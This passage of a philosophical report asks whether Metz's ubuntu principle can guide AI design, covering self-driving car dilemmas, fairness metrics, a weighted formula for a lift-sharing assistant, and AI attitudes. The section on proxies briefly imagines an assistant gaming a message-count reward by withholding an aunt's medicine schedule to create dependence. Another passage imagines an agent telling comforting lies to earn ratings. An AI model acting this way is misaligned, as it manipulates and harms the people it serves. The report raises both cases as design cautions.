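| Sympathetic impartiality (Wiredu) | Unclear. Needs a rule about whose wishes to imagine | Unclear. Needs a rule for ranking the people affected |
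| Capacity for communal relationship (Metz 2022) | Probably. Needs rules about lost capacities and the benefit of continued life | Probably. Needs a rule for weighing accuracy against long ties |

Only the religious version of vitality settles both cases directly, because it puts life ahead of everything else. Its conclusion about the ventilator is also the least consistent with the opinions in the empirical review.

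### Whose African values?

Suppose a hospital group orders software that will advise families "in line with African values". If its makers formalise vital force as Lougheed reads it, the software will advise the unconscious woman's family to keep the ventilator on. If they formalise the common good, the advice will probably be to turn it off. Choosing which principle to formalise is therefore a moral choice, and the makers can't leave it to African ethics, because philosophers in the field disagree about it.

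The makers could also make the choice without noticing. As Metz notes in his overview, African ethicists tend to praise many of the same virtues, whatever value they take to be basic. If the makers test their software on cases of generosity and cruelty, every version is likely to pass. The versions differ when the values conflict, for example when saving lives means giving up a relationship, and families are more likely to want advice about those cases.

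The makers might instead choose the theory that best fits patients' beliefs. Based on the review's evidence, this would count against an absolute duty to preserve life. But they would then be testing a moral theory against popular judgements, as Metz does, and someone who believes that life is sacred because it comes from God has little reason to accept that test.

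## Does the principle settle concrete conflicts?

A hospital group that can't choose between theories might fall back on a rule that everybody accepts. Pamela Andanda and Marcus Düwell, who want ethicists to look for common ground between cultures, point to the Golden Rule and human dignity. In his 2025 reply to critics, Metz agrees that all the long-standing traditions seem to share the Golden Rule. But he calls it indeterminate when someone must bear a burden or when a good is scarce, and he thinks such cases are common.

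Suppose one of two sisters has to give up her job to nurse their father. Each imagines being the other and realizes she would want to keep her job. If both follow the Golden Rule, both volunteer, so the rule doesn't settle which of them should stay at home.

Metz says a proper theory promises to be "much more informative and action-guiding". His principle doesn't favor either sister if they are equally close to their father, though it gives them reason to decide together and share the work. Other cases in which somebody has to lose are a better test of whether the principle can settle a conflict by itself, needs a further rule to do so, or offers only general guidance.

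### Compensation for land

When apartheid ended in 1994, white people made up about a tenth of South Africa's population and held nearly 90 per cent of its land, which the state had taken by force. By 2011, when Metz discussed the problem, the government had admitted that it would miss its target of returning 30 per cent of white-held land by 2014. The African National Congress had also said that 90 per cent of the land already returned was not productive.

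Metz rejects the assumption that a just distribution depends on what would have happened if black and white South Africans had never met. He finds it in two opposite views he had often heard. Some white South Africans said they owed nothing, because black South Africans would have been poorer if whites had never come. Some black South Africans said the state should take the land back immediately, either because they would have been richer without whites or because justice means restoring what was there before. A few thought this would be worth doing even if life expectancy and quality of life fell as they had in Zimbabwe. Metz sets aside the factual claims on both sides.

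His principle instead supports a comparison with who would own what today if the settlers had shared their technology, mining profits and political power, since they owed solidarity to the people they met. The white argument therefore fails even if its facts are correct, because improving the country doesn't make up for what the settlers took from its people.

Metz also thinks the likely effects of a policy matter. Taking land from its present owners is unfriendly, so the state may do it only if it is likely to help the people who were originally dispossessed. He doubts that seizing large amounts of land suddenly would help them, because new farmers need money and training, and the government had not provided these even to the few it had resettled. He concludes that the state need not confiscate white-held land on a mass scale and probably must not.

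He sketches a slower alternative. The state could limit land ownership to, say, 75 years, and meanwhile offer new black farmers tax breaks or cheap loans. White farmers could apologise, teach their skills and hand over a share of fertile land through their existing associations.

The principle rules out the claim that whites owe nothing, but it is much less definite about what they owe. To work out what settlement would have been fair, we need a rule for how much the settlers should have shared, and the idea of solidarity doesn't settle whether that was a tenth of the mining profits or half. We also need to know what counts as helping. Metz thinks mostly of productive farms, but getting back the hillside where its grandparents are buried may help a family even if it never sells any maize.

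Metz's rule is also hard to apply to the present owners. It permits coercion to counteract a person's own unfriendliness, but a farmer who was born after 1994 and inherited her land has dispossessed nobody. Metz compares stolen land to a stolen bicycle that the thief has given to a third party, who then has strong moral reason to return it. That seems right, but it depends on a rule about property, since the third party may have been friendly.

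Metz says he is not trying to resolve the land dispute, only to show that his theory helps clarify it. It does, mainly by exposing a bad assumption, but it gives only general guidance on how much land should change hands and how fast.

### The case against maximising utility

Metz turned to machines in "African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility", a chapter of *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (edited by Okyere-Manu, 2021). He treats machines as tools, so he asks how people should design them. In his view, if a self-driving car doesn't stop for pedestrians, whoever built it or let it onto the road has done wrong.

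Metz thinks the dominant answer has been the utilitarian one, which is to build the machine to do whatever it can expect to produce the most well-being in the long run. Programmers find this attractive because pleasures and preferences vary in strength, so it seems possible to put numbers on them. Metz presented an early version of his objections in a 2019 debate in Johannesburg with Tshilidzi Marwala, one of the writers he associates with the utilitarian approach.

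He objects that a machine built this way would fail to respect human dignity, neglect the rights of groups, violate the principle of putting family first, and forbid some sacrifices that people may make for others. He takes these values from African thought because he thinks any long-standing tradition probably has some insight to offer outsiders, not because he believes that whatever most people in a society think is right.

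Metz argues that the chapter's verdicts hold whether dignity comes from vital force or from relationships, whatever the basis of group rights, and however closely people must be related to have priority. He does not derive the verdicts from identity and solidarity, so a reader can reject his theory and still accept them. This makes the argument harder to dismiss. Metz also notes that Kantians share two of the values, dignity and the freedom to sacrifice one's own happiness for others.

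But an argument that works on almost any theory of dignity can't show that Metz's theory is a good guide for machines. Metz himself complained in 2025 that appeals to dignity lead to different conclusions, about euthanasia for example, depending on what dignity is based on. A programmer can learn from the 2021 chapter only one thing not to build. One has to apply Metz's principle to his cases to see whether it could replace utility.

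### Two cars

Metz introduces dignity with a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick. An angry mob will kill two innocent people unless the sheriff frames and executes one. Metz stipulates that nobody will discover the fraud, but still thinks the killing would be wrong, as in the organ case.

Metz then considers two self-driving cars. One will hit two pedestrians if it carries on and one if it turns, and Metz thinks it is right for the car to turn. The other is carrying two critically injured passengers who will die unless it runs over a pedestrian to reach hospital in time. Metz says the pedestrian's right to life forbids this, even though each car would kill one innocent pedestrian and save two people.

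Metz's rule about unfriendliness settles the hospital case and gives the answer he wants. Running the pedestrian over is extremely unfriendly, and he has done nothing unfriendly that needs to be counteracted. If the car waits for him, the passengers will die of their injuries, but nobody will have treated them in an unfriendly way.

The case of the turning car is harder. The lone pedestrian is as innocent as the one on the way to the hospital, so the rule seems to forbid turning. But the two people ahead are innocent too, so the rule also seems to forbid carrying on. Counting deaths doesn't obviously help, because human rights as Metz defines them hold even when breaking one would slightly reduce the total number of violations, as it would here.

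So Metz needs a further rule that permits the turn but still forbids the dash to hospital. The obvious candidate, a ban on using people as means, doesn't distinguish these two cases, because in both of them the other two people would still live if the pedestrian jumped clear. The ban does work well in the organ case, where the doctor needs the patient's body to save the other three. The makers' intentions don't distinguish the two car cases either, because the makers of both cars want to save two people and would be glad if the pedestrian escaped.

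A more promising rule the makers could add is that one may steer an existing danger towards fewer people, but may not create a new danger to rescue people from something else. The turning car is already a danger to the people in front of it, and turning directs that danger towards fewer people. The passengers in the other car are in danger from their injuries, and the car would save them by endangering someone who was otherwise safe. The rule therefore supports both of Metz's verdicts, and it also protects the organ donor. Many philosophers who write about runaway trolleys accept some version of it.

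This rule is difficult to derive from identity and solidarity, though. One could argue that people who share a street would agree in advance that cars should turn towards the smaller group, since this lowers everyone's risk. But they might also agree to let cars run over one person to get two to hospital, because any of them could be a passenger one day. If that kind of agreement justifies turning the car, it also justifies running someone over on the way to hospital. The principle therefore settles the case of the turning car only if combined with a rule about the source of the danger, which Metz would have to take from somewhere else.

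### A weapon and three robots

Metz uses the example of an automated weapon to argue for group rights. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981 gives rights to peoples as well as individuals, including the right to resist domination. Metz imagines foreign powers enslaving a small African people and forcing them to mine minerals for foreign economies. If enough foreigners prospered, utilitarianism could permit this and forbid the people to resist. A weapon that maximised utility would then fight for the oppressors, whereas Metz thinks a morally justified one would help the oppressed, however many people benefited from the oppression.

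His principle supports the same verdict, and does so clearly for anyone who willingly takes part in enslaving others, if nothing gentler would stop them. But it doesn't need a group right to reach that verdict, since slavery wrongs each person enslaved. The weapon's makers would also need a rule about conscripts. A young man who guards the mine because his officers will shoot him if he refuses is dangerous but not clearly unfriendly, like the blameless carrier of a disease.

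Metz illustrates putting family first with a household robot. In his view, it should be hospitable to visitors, but if it can save only one life it should, "at least as a default", save its owner's mother rather than a visitor who isn't close to the family. A utilitarian robot might save the visitor, especially if the mother was old and ill.

When the mother and the visitor are in equal danger, Metz's rule about longer and stronger ties supports saving the mother. But the robot has no mother of its own, so its makers need a rule about whose ties it should follow. In a married couple's house, the mother may be the husband's and the visitor may be the wife's oldest friend. The word "default" also implies exceptions. If the robot has a nine in ten chance of saving the visitor and a one in ten chance of saving the mother, many people would want it to go to the visitor. Metz doesn't specify what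 odds justify an exception, so his principle settles this conflict only if rules are added for that and for whose ties to follow.

He also describes a doctor who has programmed a robot to nurse a long-standing patient in hospital. He thinks the doctor would be wrong to let the robot disregard this patient whenever another doctor's patient has slightly greater needs.

This is less convincing than the case of the mother. The other patient's doctor may also have known him for years, and then the two relationships cancel out. If every doctor's robot favours familiar patients, newcomers to the area will get less nursing than equally sick lifelong residents. A nursing robot in a public hospital is also a public resource, and Metz himself remarks, while explaining the appeal of utilitarianism, that it would be plainly unjust for officials to use public jobs and money to benefit their own families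 at the expense of general welfare.

As with the lawyer's two clients, the doctor's duty seems to come from her role. In any case, the robot needs a rule for how much greater a stranger's need must be before it leaves its patient. It should presumably leave a patient who wants his pillow moved if a stranger can't breathe, but someone has to decide the less extreme cases. The principle gives a definite answer given that rule and another about when closeness may count at all in a public service.

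Metz's remaining objection is that utilitarianism forbids some kinds of generosity. If a hungry mother would benefit more from a meal than her hungry son, utilitarianism forbids her to give it to him. It would also forbid a parent to set a care robot to rescue her sickly child first in a fire if her own survival would do more good. Metz thinks she may choose this setting, just as a senior officer may set a weapons system to value his own life below the lives of two other soldiers.

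The principle clearly permits the parent's choice if it puts only her at risk, because she is taking that risk out of solidarity with her child. Whether it permits the choice is less clear if she has two other children who would lose their mother. And since Metz accepts duties to oneself, a depressed parent who sets the value of her own life at zero may be wronging herself. The makers would need rules for both cases before they could say that the principle permits every such setting.

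### A promotion in Harare

People who ask an AI system for advice usually have less dramatic problems. A 2026 essay in the magazine *Aeon* gives the example of a woman in Harare who asks a language model whether to take a promotion that would move her far from her community. Neither choice requires her to be very unfriendly to anyone, so Metz's rule about unfriendliness hardly applies. Any guidance has to come from the positive part of his theory, which gives her reason to form relationships, maintain them and help people.

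To apply the principle, the model would need to find out a good deal more:

- who relies on her now, and whether anyone else could take over
- which of her relationships would survive on phone calls and visits
- how long and how close those relationships have been
- what she has promised, and to whom
- whom she could help with the higher salary and the new position
- whether she has discussed the move with the people it would affect
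- what the job means to her

A good careers adviser would ask some of these questions anyway. The question about discussing the move with her family is more distinctive of Metz's view, because deciding with them is already a way of treating them as part of a "we", whatever they decide.

The answers might settle the question. Suppose her mother needs someone to take her to dialysis three times a week, nobody else can do it, her mother can't move, and the new salary wouldn't pay for a carer. The principle favours staying, because on any plausible weighting her mother's life matters more than a better job. Suppose instead that her mother is healthy, her brother lives next door, and the whole family has urged her to go because the money would keep her nieces in school. The principle favours going, unless she doesn't want to.

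In a more typical version, the reasons on each side are more evenly balanced. Her mother would be safe but lonely. The savings club she has run for eleven years would probably fold. The money would keep two nieces in school, and she would manage forty people, some of whom might become friends. She has wanted a job like this since she was twenty-five.

The model's answer depends somewhat on which version of the principle it uses. Under the 2007 version, she should promote communal relationships, so new friends count as well as old ones, and someone who makes friends easily might have to go. The 2011 version requires her to be as friendly as she can, which she could do either by keeping her mother company or by paying the school fees. Under the 2022 version, both choices are probably permissible, with strong reasons on each side. Solidarity with her nieces favours going, while solidarity with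 her mother and her identity with the club favour staying. Her duties to herself also count, but Metz hasn't settled how much.

So the principle guides the decision here without settling it, but it rules out some ways of acting. She shouldn't leave without telling her mother, and her relatives may not force her to stay, because communal relationship depends on people staying together freely.

A model that stopped here would set out the reasons, suggest that she talk to her mother and the club, and leave the decision to her. If it then recommended staying, that recommendation would come from its training, not from the principle.

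Metz would object to that tendency if it were stronger for women than for men. In the 2025 reply, he observes that African traditions have often assigned education and employment by gender, and rejects this as sexist. His principle gives no reason to treat a son's career differently from a daughter's, since both have the same capacity for communal relationship. The model's makers could check for this difference by changing the woman in the question to a man and seeing whether the model's response still includes a question about who will look after his mother.

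### "No algorithm"

Metz acknowledges a similar limit in his reply to the environmental ethicist Darrel Moellendorf, who doubted that the theory could deal with extinctions and collapsing ecosystems. Metz answers that we have reason to protect ecosystems for the sake of the individual animals and people who depend on them. But these reasons can conflict, since killing or redirecting a predator might save more animals now, while leaving it alone might keep the ecosystem stable and sustain even more lives. He says that we have "calculating and balancing to do", often with imperfect information, and that he has "no algorithm to suggest going forward".

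He says this only about the environment. The promotion is in one way a harder case than the predator. Much of the difficulty with the predator is predicting how many animals will live, but the woman in Harare could know exactly what would happen if she left and still not know how to compare her mother's loneliness with her nieces' education.

Utilitarianism comes closest to providing an algorithm. Metz grants that AI might be very good at estimating pleasure and pain, though he notes that Allen, Varner and Zinser doubted in 2000 that anyone could program in enough information about long-term results. Even with that information, utilitarians would still disagree about whether well-being consists of pleasant experiences, satisfied preferences or positive emotions. If the mother sincerely wants her daughter to go but will be miserable afterwards, the move satisfies her preference but reduces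 her pleasure. A utilitarian model needs a rule about which of these to count, just as a model that follows Metz needs a rule about closeness and need.

Once utilitarianism has such a rule, it gives a verdict in every case, given the facts. The utilitarian verdicts below follow Metz's descriptions where he gives them, and the grades for his principle are inferred from his wording.

| Case | Metz's principle | Utilitarianism |
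|---|---|---|
| Land | Determinate against the claim that whites owe nothing; orienting on how much to return | Adopt whichever policy does the most good |
| Turning car | Determinate given a rule about the source of the danger | Hit the one pedestrian |
| Car going to hospital | Determinate: do not run over the pedestrian | Run over the pedestrian |
| Weapon | Determinate against willing enslavers; needs a rule about conscripts | Help the enslavers if enough people gain |
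| Mother or visitor | Determinate given rules about whose ties count and when the default gives way | Save whoever would benefit more |
| Nursing robot | Determinate given rules about need and public services | Nurse the needier patient |
| Parent who puts her child first | Determinate if only she bears the cost; otherwise needs a rule about dependants | Forbid it if her own survival would do more good |
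| Promotion | Orienting, except in the extreme versions | Choose whichever adds more well-being |

The answers in the utilitarian column are more definite, but most people would reject the ones about the weapon and the car going to hospital. Metz's chapter sets aside indirect versions of utilitarianism. One such version, which Woodard suggested, could let household robots put family first on the grounds that people live better when they can rely on their families. Metz believes many of his objections also apply to indirect versions, but says that showing this would take more work.

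Other theories don't clearly settle the promotion case better. According to Metz's chapter, Kantians mainly explain duties to particular people by promises or by benefits accepted from a cooperative scheme. The woman never promised to live near her mother, but she has benefited from the savings club for eleven years, so on this account she might owe more to the club than to her mother.

Etieyibo's need-only rule is simpler than Metz's combination of need and closeness, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do when the mother and the visitor are in equal danger. In the Harare case, applying it requires a way to compare the need for company with the need for schooling, and it might direct the woman to spend her new salary on strangers who are worse off than her nieces.

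Metz compared his principle with the Golden Rule, and his principle settles conflicts better when someone's rights are at stake. A programmer who applies the Golden Rule by imagining being the pedestrian and then the injured passengers will want opposite things from the car, while Metz's principle forbids running the pedestrian over. The advantage is smaller for the woman in Harare, who would learn which questions to ask but would still have to decide how much her mother's company matters.

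## Can ubuntu become a fairness criterion or a training objective?

Engineers who want a machine to respect a value usually have to express it as a number. A fairness criterion is a test they apply to a system's decisions, such as whether a bank's software approves loans at the same rate for two groups. A training objective is a quantity that training adjusts the system to increase. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that receive higher rewards. To use ubuntu in either way, someone has to decide what to measure.

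### What fairness measures count

Suppose a bank's software handles loan applications from two villages, and we know who would repay.

| | Hill | River |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved, would repay | 45 | 18 |
| Approved, would default | 5 | 2 |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups. The software fails this test because it approves 50 per cent of applicants from Hill and 20 per cent from River. But its approvals are equally reliable in both villages, since 90 per cent of approved applicants from each would repay.

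Equalized odds requires both error rates to be the same in each group. The software wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the good applicants in each village, but it lends to 10 per cent of the people in Hill who would default (5 of 50) and only 2.5 per cent of those in River (2 of 80). The bank could equalize the second rate by approving six more defaulters from River, but then only 18 of its 26 borrowers there would repay, or about 69 per cent. Many fairness criteria conflict in this way when groups differ, as *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) explains using software that predicts reoffending.

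Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) defines it as giving similar people similar outcomes regardless of protected attributes such as race or sex. A tester can change an applicant's sex in the data and see whether the decision changes. This method is called "relational", but it relates two rows of data, which can describe people who have never met.

Suppose the bank makes its predictions by paying villagers to report on their neighbours' spending. The predictions are good, so the table stays the same, but people in both villages stop trusting each other. Metz would call this division. None of these measures would reflect it, because they are based only on what happens to each applicant and leave out the relationships between applicants.

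*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) lists a definition that comes closer, "fairness in relational domains", which considers people's social and organisational connections. Under this definition, the bank might be able to count an applicant's membership of a savings club in her favour. But the definition seems to treat her connections as information for deciding her case, so the bank could meet it and still pay her neighbours to inform on her.

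A bank that cared about the villagers' relationships could ask them, before and after it introduced the software, how many neighbours they would lend money to. This crude measure would at least detect the damage. The bank would still have to decide how large a drop was acceptable in return for more accurate lending.

### What people have built or proposed

Most technical work that invokes ubuntu is about how people should build AI, not what a system should maximise. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that trust in AI is a moral relationship between people, not a property that engineers can certify. It proposes four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and design publicity, which means explaining openly why a system works as it does and what values it encodes.

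They apply these principles to each stage of software development. For a program that advises doctors on antibiotics, patients, doctors and pharmacists would help decide what the program is for, which records it may use and what counts as success. They might define success as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays to treatment. They might also check whether doctors are getting tired of the program's alerts. Testers would look for ways someone could use its recommendations to coerce patients. If the program caused harm, the team would have to admit it and work to repair the damage.

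A development team could follow this advice, but any good hospital might choose the same measure of success. Ubuntu mostly affects who chooses the measure, and the principles don't specify what to do if pharmacists want to cut prescriptions further than patients do. Amugongo and colleagues are more definite about schools, where they say an AI tutor meant to replace teachers would contradict solidarity by isolating learners. That rules out a product someone might well want to sell. They acknowledge that they offer no metrics for evaluating trust.

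*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) provides some evidence about what trust means to Africans who work with AI. Its survey asked 36 questions in English of 157 people who had grown up across 25 African countries and had a professional or educational interest in the technology. Most were recruited through workshops in Namibia and Ghana in 2023, and nine in ten had a university degree.

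Respondents trusted AI less when it was likely to use personal data, as in banking, employment and policing. Of the 111 who lived in Africa, 76 trusted it in the medical scenarios, compared with 16 of the 46 who lived elsewhere. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that people still living in their native country might have a long-standing connection with their "local doctor". If so, their answers may reflect trust in the doctor more than trust in the software. When respondents described trust in their own words, many mentioned goodwill, honesty or having someone's best interests at heart.

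Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that people must always consider their families, neighbours and colleagues. They split over whether everyone has the right to do whatever they want without considering how their communities might judge them. Small majorities in Namibia and South Africa agreed, while 83 per cent in Zambia and 60 per cent in Ethiopia disagreed. The comparison included any country with at least five respondents, so it is weak evidence about whole populations. It still suggests that a survey may not yield a single set of "African" weights, because people who agree that relationships matter can disagree about how much those relationships should limit individual freedom.

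Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) criticizes writers on AI for often introducing ubuntu as an alternative to individualism without showing how it changes a decision. The post makes an exception for work on data. One person's data can reveal things about other people, so her consent alone may not justify collecting it. Some writers therefore propose that communities govern data as a shared resource. This would change which data developers may use for training, but not the training objective.

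*Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* (Primus, 2026) describes a scorecard that rates AI partnerships on ownership, skills, data sovereignty, governance and socio-economic impact. A partnership could score well on all five while its model gave people bad advice. WACC's *Weaving the digital web* presents the working translation and speech-recognition models of Masakhane, an African research community, as built in the spirit of ubuntu. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Ubuntu and AI* says the same of the systems built by Lelapa AI, an African research and product lab. Both use ubuntu to explain why people build these systems and for whom.

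*Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes building ubuntu's social outlook into how AI reasons, but the proposal is conceptual. There seem to be no published reward functions or multi-agent systems based on ubuntu, and no sizeable dataset of ubuntu judgements. Western theories have much more data available. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses existing training sets of 18,200 examples for deontology (the ethics of duty) and 13,700 for utilitarianism. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar, 2025) describes a dataset of moral dilemmas in six languages, none from sub-Saharan Africa.

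Developers could also put ubuntu in a model's constitution, a list of written principles that a language model uses during training to criticise and revise its own answers. No major ubuntu constitution seems to exist. An instruction such as "act with ubuntu" would be easy to write, but it might have little effect. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) had a small language model check its own outputs against a broad ethical question while it trained on a task known to make models misbehave. He tried several questions, including ones based on Asimov's laws of robotics, "what would Jesus do?" and the standard of a law-abiding, reasonable person, and the choice between them made a negligible difference.

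But Kolář scored the models on 24 harmless questions, to see whether they had started behaving badly in general. Principles based on Asimov, Jesus or a law-abiding person would presumably all rule that out, so the experiment doesn't show that the wording would be unimportant when an aunt and a stranger both need help. *C3AI* (2025) did find that ethical and rights-based principles were better at steering conversations towards answers people preferred than principles about neutrality, caution and cultural sensitivity.

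A model that judged its own answers by ubuntu would also have to understand the concept. *Insidious by Design* (2026), a small exploratory study, gave four chatbots identical prompts, including requests for stories about characters whose names suggested a particular race and gender. It argues that when the models express African characters' personhood mainly through sacrifice for their families, they are interpreting ubuntu in individualist terms. If so, simply telling a model to follow ubuntu could reinforce a stereotype.

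### A worked example

Metz's principle is more specific than the word "ubuntu" alone, so it is a better starting point. The following procedure is this report's illustration, not Metz's proposal.

Sipho has a car and one free morning, and an assistant on his phone sorts requests for lifts. His aunt has an eye clinic appointment that she waited months for. A stranger who has just moved to the district needs a nurse to dress an infected wound. The aunt's need is 4 out of 10 and the stranger's is 7. On a scale from 0 to 1, Sipho's tie to his aunt is 0.9 and to the stranger is 0.

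The assistant first removes every option that treats an innocent person in a very unfriendly way. It could get both of Sipho's passengers to their appointments by secretly taking over a taxi that another woman has booked for her dialysis. That would help the passengers most, but missing dialysis could kill her, so the assistant discards the option. This step comes first because, in Metz's ordering, the rights of innocent people limit what anyone may do for those close to them.

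The assistant then ranks the remaining options by multiplying need by strength of tie:

score = need × (1 + *w* × tie)

Here *w* is the weight given to ties. The 1 is there because strangers matter too. If the assistant simply multiplied need by tie, the stranger would score zero even if he were dying.

| Weight *w* | Aunt | Stranger | Who gets the lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Stranger |
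| 0.5 | 5.8 | 7.0 | Stranger |
| 1 | 7.6 | 7.0 | Aunt |
| 2 | 11.2 | 7.0 | Aunt |

The ranking flips when *w* is about 0.83. Nothing about the aunt, the stranger or Sipho has changed.

Metz's ordering does limit the weight. He thinks the moderate interests of someone close may sometimes come before a stranger's urgent ones. If this is such a case, *w* has to be above 0.83 for the aunt to go first. He also thinks trivial interests should not come first. If the aunt only wanted a lift to a sale, with a need of 1, she would outscore the stranger once *w* rose above about 6.7. Weights of 1 and 6 are therefore both consistent with Metz's ordering here, although they would give different results in many other cases.

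Even this range depends on invented figures for need and on the choice to multiply, which makes a tie count for more as the need grows. Adding need and tie would make the tie count for the same amount whatever the need. Metz gives no reason to prefer either formula and doesn't say how to measure a tie. If the aunt's tie were 0.5 instead of 0.9, a weight of 1 would give her a score of 6, and the stranger would get the lift.

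Metz says that a person *can* have sufficient reason to put an intimate's moderate interests first, which leaves Sipho free to take either passenger. The formula also removes that freedom, because it ranks one passenger above the other. The assistant could treat close scores as a tie and ask Sipho, but its makers would then have to decide how close the scores must be.

The first step needs numbers as well. Taking over the taxi would be less serious if the woman had booked it to go to the hairdresser, and someone has to decide whether that is still "very" unfriendly. Risk makes the problem harder. Every car journey carries a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, so an assistant that removed every option carrying this risk would leave Sipho no way to travel by car.

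*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to deal with this. It ranks moral norms and gives each one a weight so large that a small improvement on it outweighs everything ranked below. In its example of a robot beside a trolley track, not pushing someone into the trolley's path has a weight of 200, and minimising deaths has a weight of 1. The top weight is 200 because the paper sets the smallest difference that counts at one hundredth. Lowering the chance of a push by one percentage point is therefore worth 2 points, while minimising deaths can never be worth more than 1.

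Below that limit, the order can reverse. Lowering the chance of a push by 0.4 percentage points is worth only 0.8 points, so a large enough reduction in deaths can outweigh it. The makers of Sipho's assistant could use the same method, but they would be choosing how much risk to an innocent person to ignore.

The problem of missing weights also arises outside ubuntu. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020), which explores how agents could act on several moral theories at once, lists trading off incomparable reward functions among the technical difficulties. Utilitarians can avoid that trade-off by using only one theory, but Metz's principle involves a similar one even when used alone, because need and closeness are different things.

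### Message counts and other proxies

The assistant can't observe a tie directly, so it has to use a measurable proxy for closeness, such as how often two people exchange messages. By that measure, Sipho's closest relationship might be with a landlord who keeps messaging him about late rent. His aunt, who dislikes phones, might get 0.2. With a weight of 1, her score would fall to 4.8 and the stranger would go first, even though the assistant's makers meant the weight to favour relatives like her.

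People could also learn to influence the proxy. If messages move someone up the queue, a cousin who wants lifts has a reason to send more.

The danger is greater when engineers use the proxy as a reward. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) uses the term "reward hacking" for the unintended outcomes of training on an approximate proxy. Suppose engineers want the assistant to strengthen family ties, so they reward it whenever Sipho and his aunt exchange messages. It could stop showing the aunt her medicine schedule and tell her to ask Sipho before each dose. Their messages would rise from two a week to three a day. By this measure their relationship would be much stronger, but she could no longer manage her own medicine, and he might start to dread her messages.

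If the reward also counted messages to the assistant, it could make both of them depend on the assistant instead. Amugongo and colleagues say that designers violate norms of respect and honesty when they encourage over-reliance or emotional attachment that leads to deception and manipulation. Rennie Naidoo asks in *Can Ubuntu survive the age of AI?* (Wits University, 2026) what happens to care and obligation when machines mediate more of our relationships.

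Engineers can't solve this by penalising all dependence. The aunt doesn't drive, so she depends on lifts, and Metz bases dignity partly on our ability to receive care from others. Engineers would do better to distinguish needs she already had from needs the assistant created. To detect the second kind, they could check from time to time what she can still do with the assistant switched off.

Metz's definition of identity also suggests a better proxy than messages. People share an identity only if each includes the other in their "we", so the assistant could ask Sipho and his aunt separately whom they feel close to, and count a tie only when each names the other. That would exclude the landlord, and probably the cousin. Their answers would still reveal little about solidarity, because it includes sympathy, an attitude that is hard to infer from a list of names.

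### Could local people set the weights?

Sipho's neighbours might be better placed than a distant company to choose the weight. *AI Governance and Accountability* (2024) describes a precedent for letting the public shape a model's values. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution. Anthropic trained one model on the public's version and another on its own. The first model had lower bias scores across nine social dimensions, especially disability status and physical appearance.

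Researchers could show residents pairs of requests and ask who should get the lift, so residents wouldn't need to understand the formula. A resident who would choose the stranger in the original case has a weight below 0.83. If she would choose the aunt once the aunt's need rose from 4 to 5, her weight is above 0.44. A few more questions would narrow the range, assuming she answers consistently and accepts the scores for need.

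But her neighbour might have a weight of 2. An average would match neither person's weight, and choosing one of the two requires a procedure for group decisions. The weight would also come from the residents rather than from Metz's principle. Asking them arguably fits ubuntu, though, because it treats them as partners in a shared project.

The stranger is the person most likely to be missing from the meeting, because he has just arrived and nobody knows him. A high weight for ties also hurts him more than anyone else in the district, while residents who have relatives with cars benefit from it. The organisers could specifically invite newcomers, and design publicity would require the makers to publish the weight and explain it. The stranger could then at least find out why the aunt got the lift, and object.

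## Can an AI system satisfy a principle that asks for attitudes?

Publishing the weight would let the stranger argue with the people who chose it, but Sipho's assistant still wouldn't care whether he got to the nurse. That may be a problem, because Metz's account seems to require care. By his definitions, people who share an identity think of themselves as a "we", and people who show solidarity help one another out of sympathy.

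Suppose a district council puts an AI agent in charge of repairing its forty boreholes. For three months the agent orders parts, books mechanics and answers villagers' messages. It is polite and mostly punctual, and it writes things like "we should have our pump back by Friday". The agent helps people, but it is less clear whether it has the attitudes Metz describes.

### The components one by one

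Identity requires the villagers to include the agent in their "we", which they might do whatever goes on inside it. The agent also has to think of itself as part of the group, and writing "our pump" is poor evidence that it does, since a bank can write to "our family of customers" without thinking of itself as part of a family.

Shared goals and coordination are harder to classify. The agent coordinates with mechanics every day in the ordinary sense, but Metz has a more demanding kind of cooperation in mind. The cooperator has to be aware of another mind as distinct from its own, and has to restrain its own inclinations in order to advance what it takes to be the other's ends. Metz explained this in reply to Moellendorf, who had cited studies of wolves and orcas as evidence that some animals can cooperate with us. Metz doubts that the studies show this kind of cooperation in wolves and orcas,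 though he thinks the evidence for chimpanzees is probably stronger.

Suppose a mechanic mentions a funeral, and the agent moves his job to Monday although this makes its schedule worse. Metz doesn't specify whether "aware" means keeping track of what someone else wants or being consciously aware of it. The agent may well be aware in the first sense, but moving the job doesn't show whether it is aware in the second.

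One component of solidarity, acting so as to help, is plainly behaviour. Wishing people well, believing they are worthy of help and aiming to help them are attitudes. Many philosophers think a state counts as a belief or an aim because of its causes and effects. On this view, the belief that a well is dry is whatever state tends to be caused by a dry well and to make you look elsewhere for water, so software could have beliefs. Philosophers who think beliefs require consciousness would disagree.

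Helping for the other person's sake depends on the agent's motive. Suppose the agent was trained to earn high ratings from villagers, and a woman would rate it more highly if it told her a comforting lie about a delay in her water supply. If it tells her the truth because she needs to arrange another source, that is some evidence that it is pursuing her good rather than the rating. The last component, feeling good when others benefit and bad when they suffer, requires the agent to have feelings.

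Metz wrote these definitions for people, so applying them to an AI agent, as the table does, is an inference.

| Component | Is behaviour enough? |
|---|---|
| Thinks of itself as part of a "we" | No, it needs a thought |
| Others include it in their "we" | This depends on the others |
| Shares the group's goals | No, it needs aims |
| Coordinates with the group | Yes in the ordinary sense, but Metz's stricter sense needs awareness of other minds |
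| Wishes others well | No, it needs a desire |
| Believes they are worthy of help | No, it needs a belief |
| Aims to help | No, it needs an aim |
| Acts so as to help | Yes |
| Helps for their sake | No, it needs a motive |
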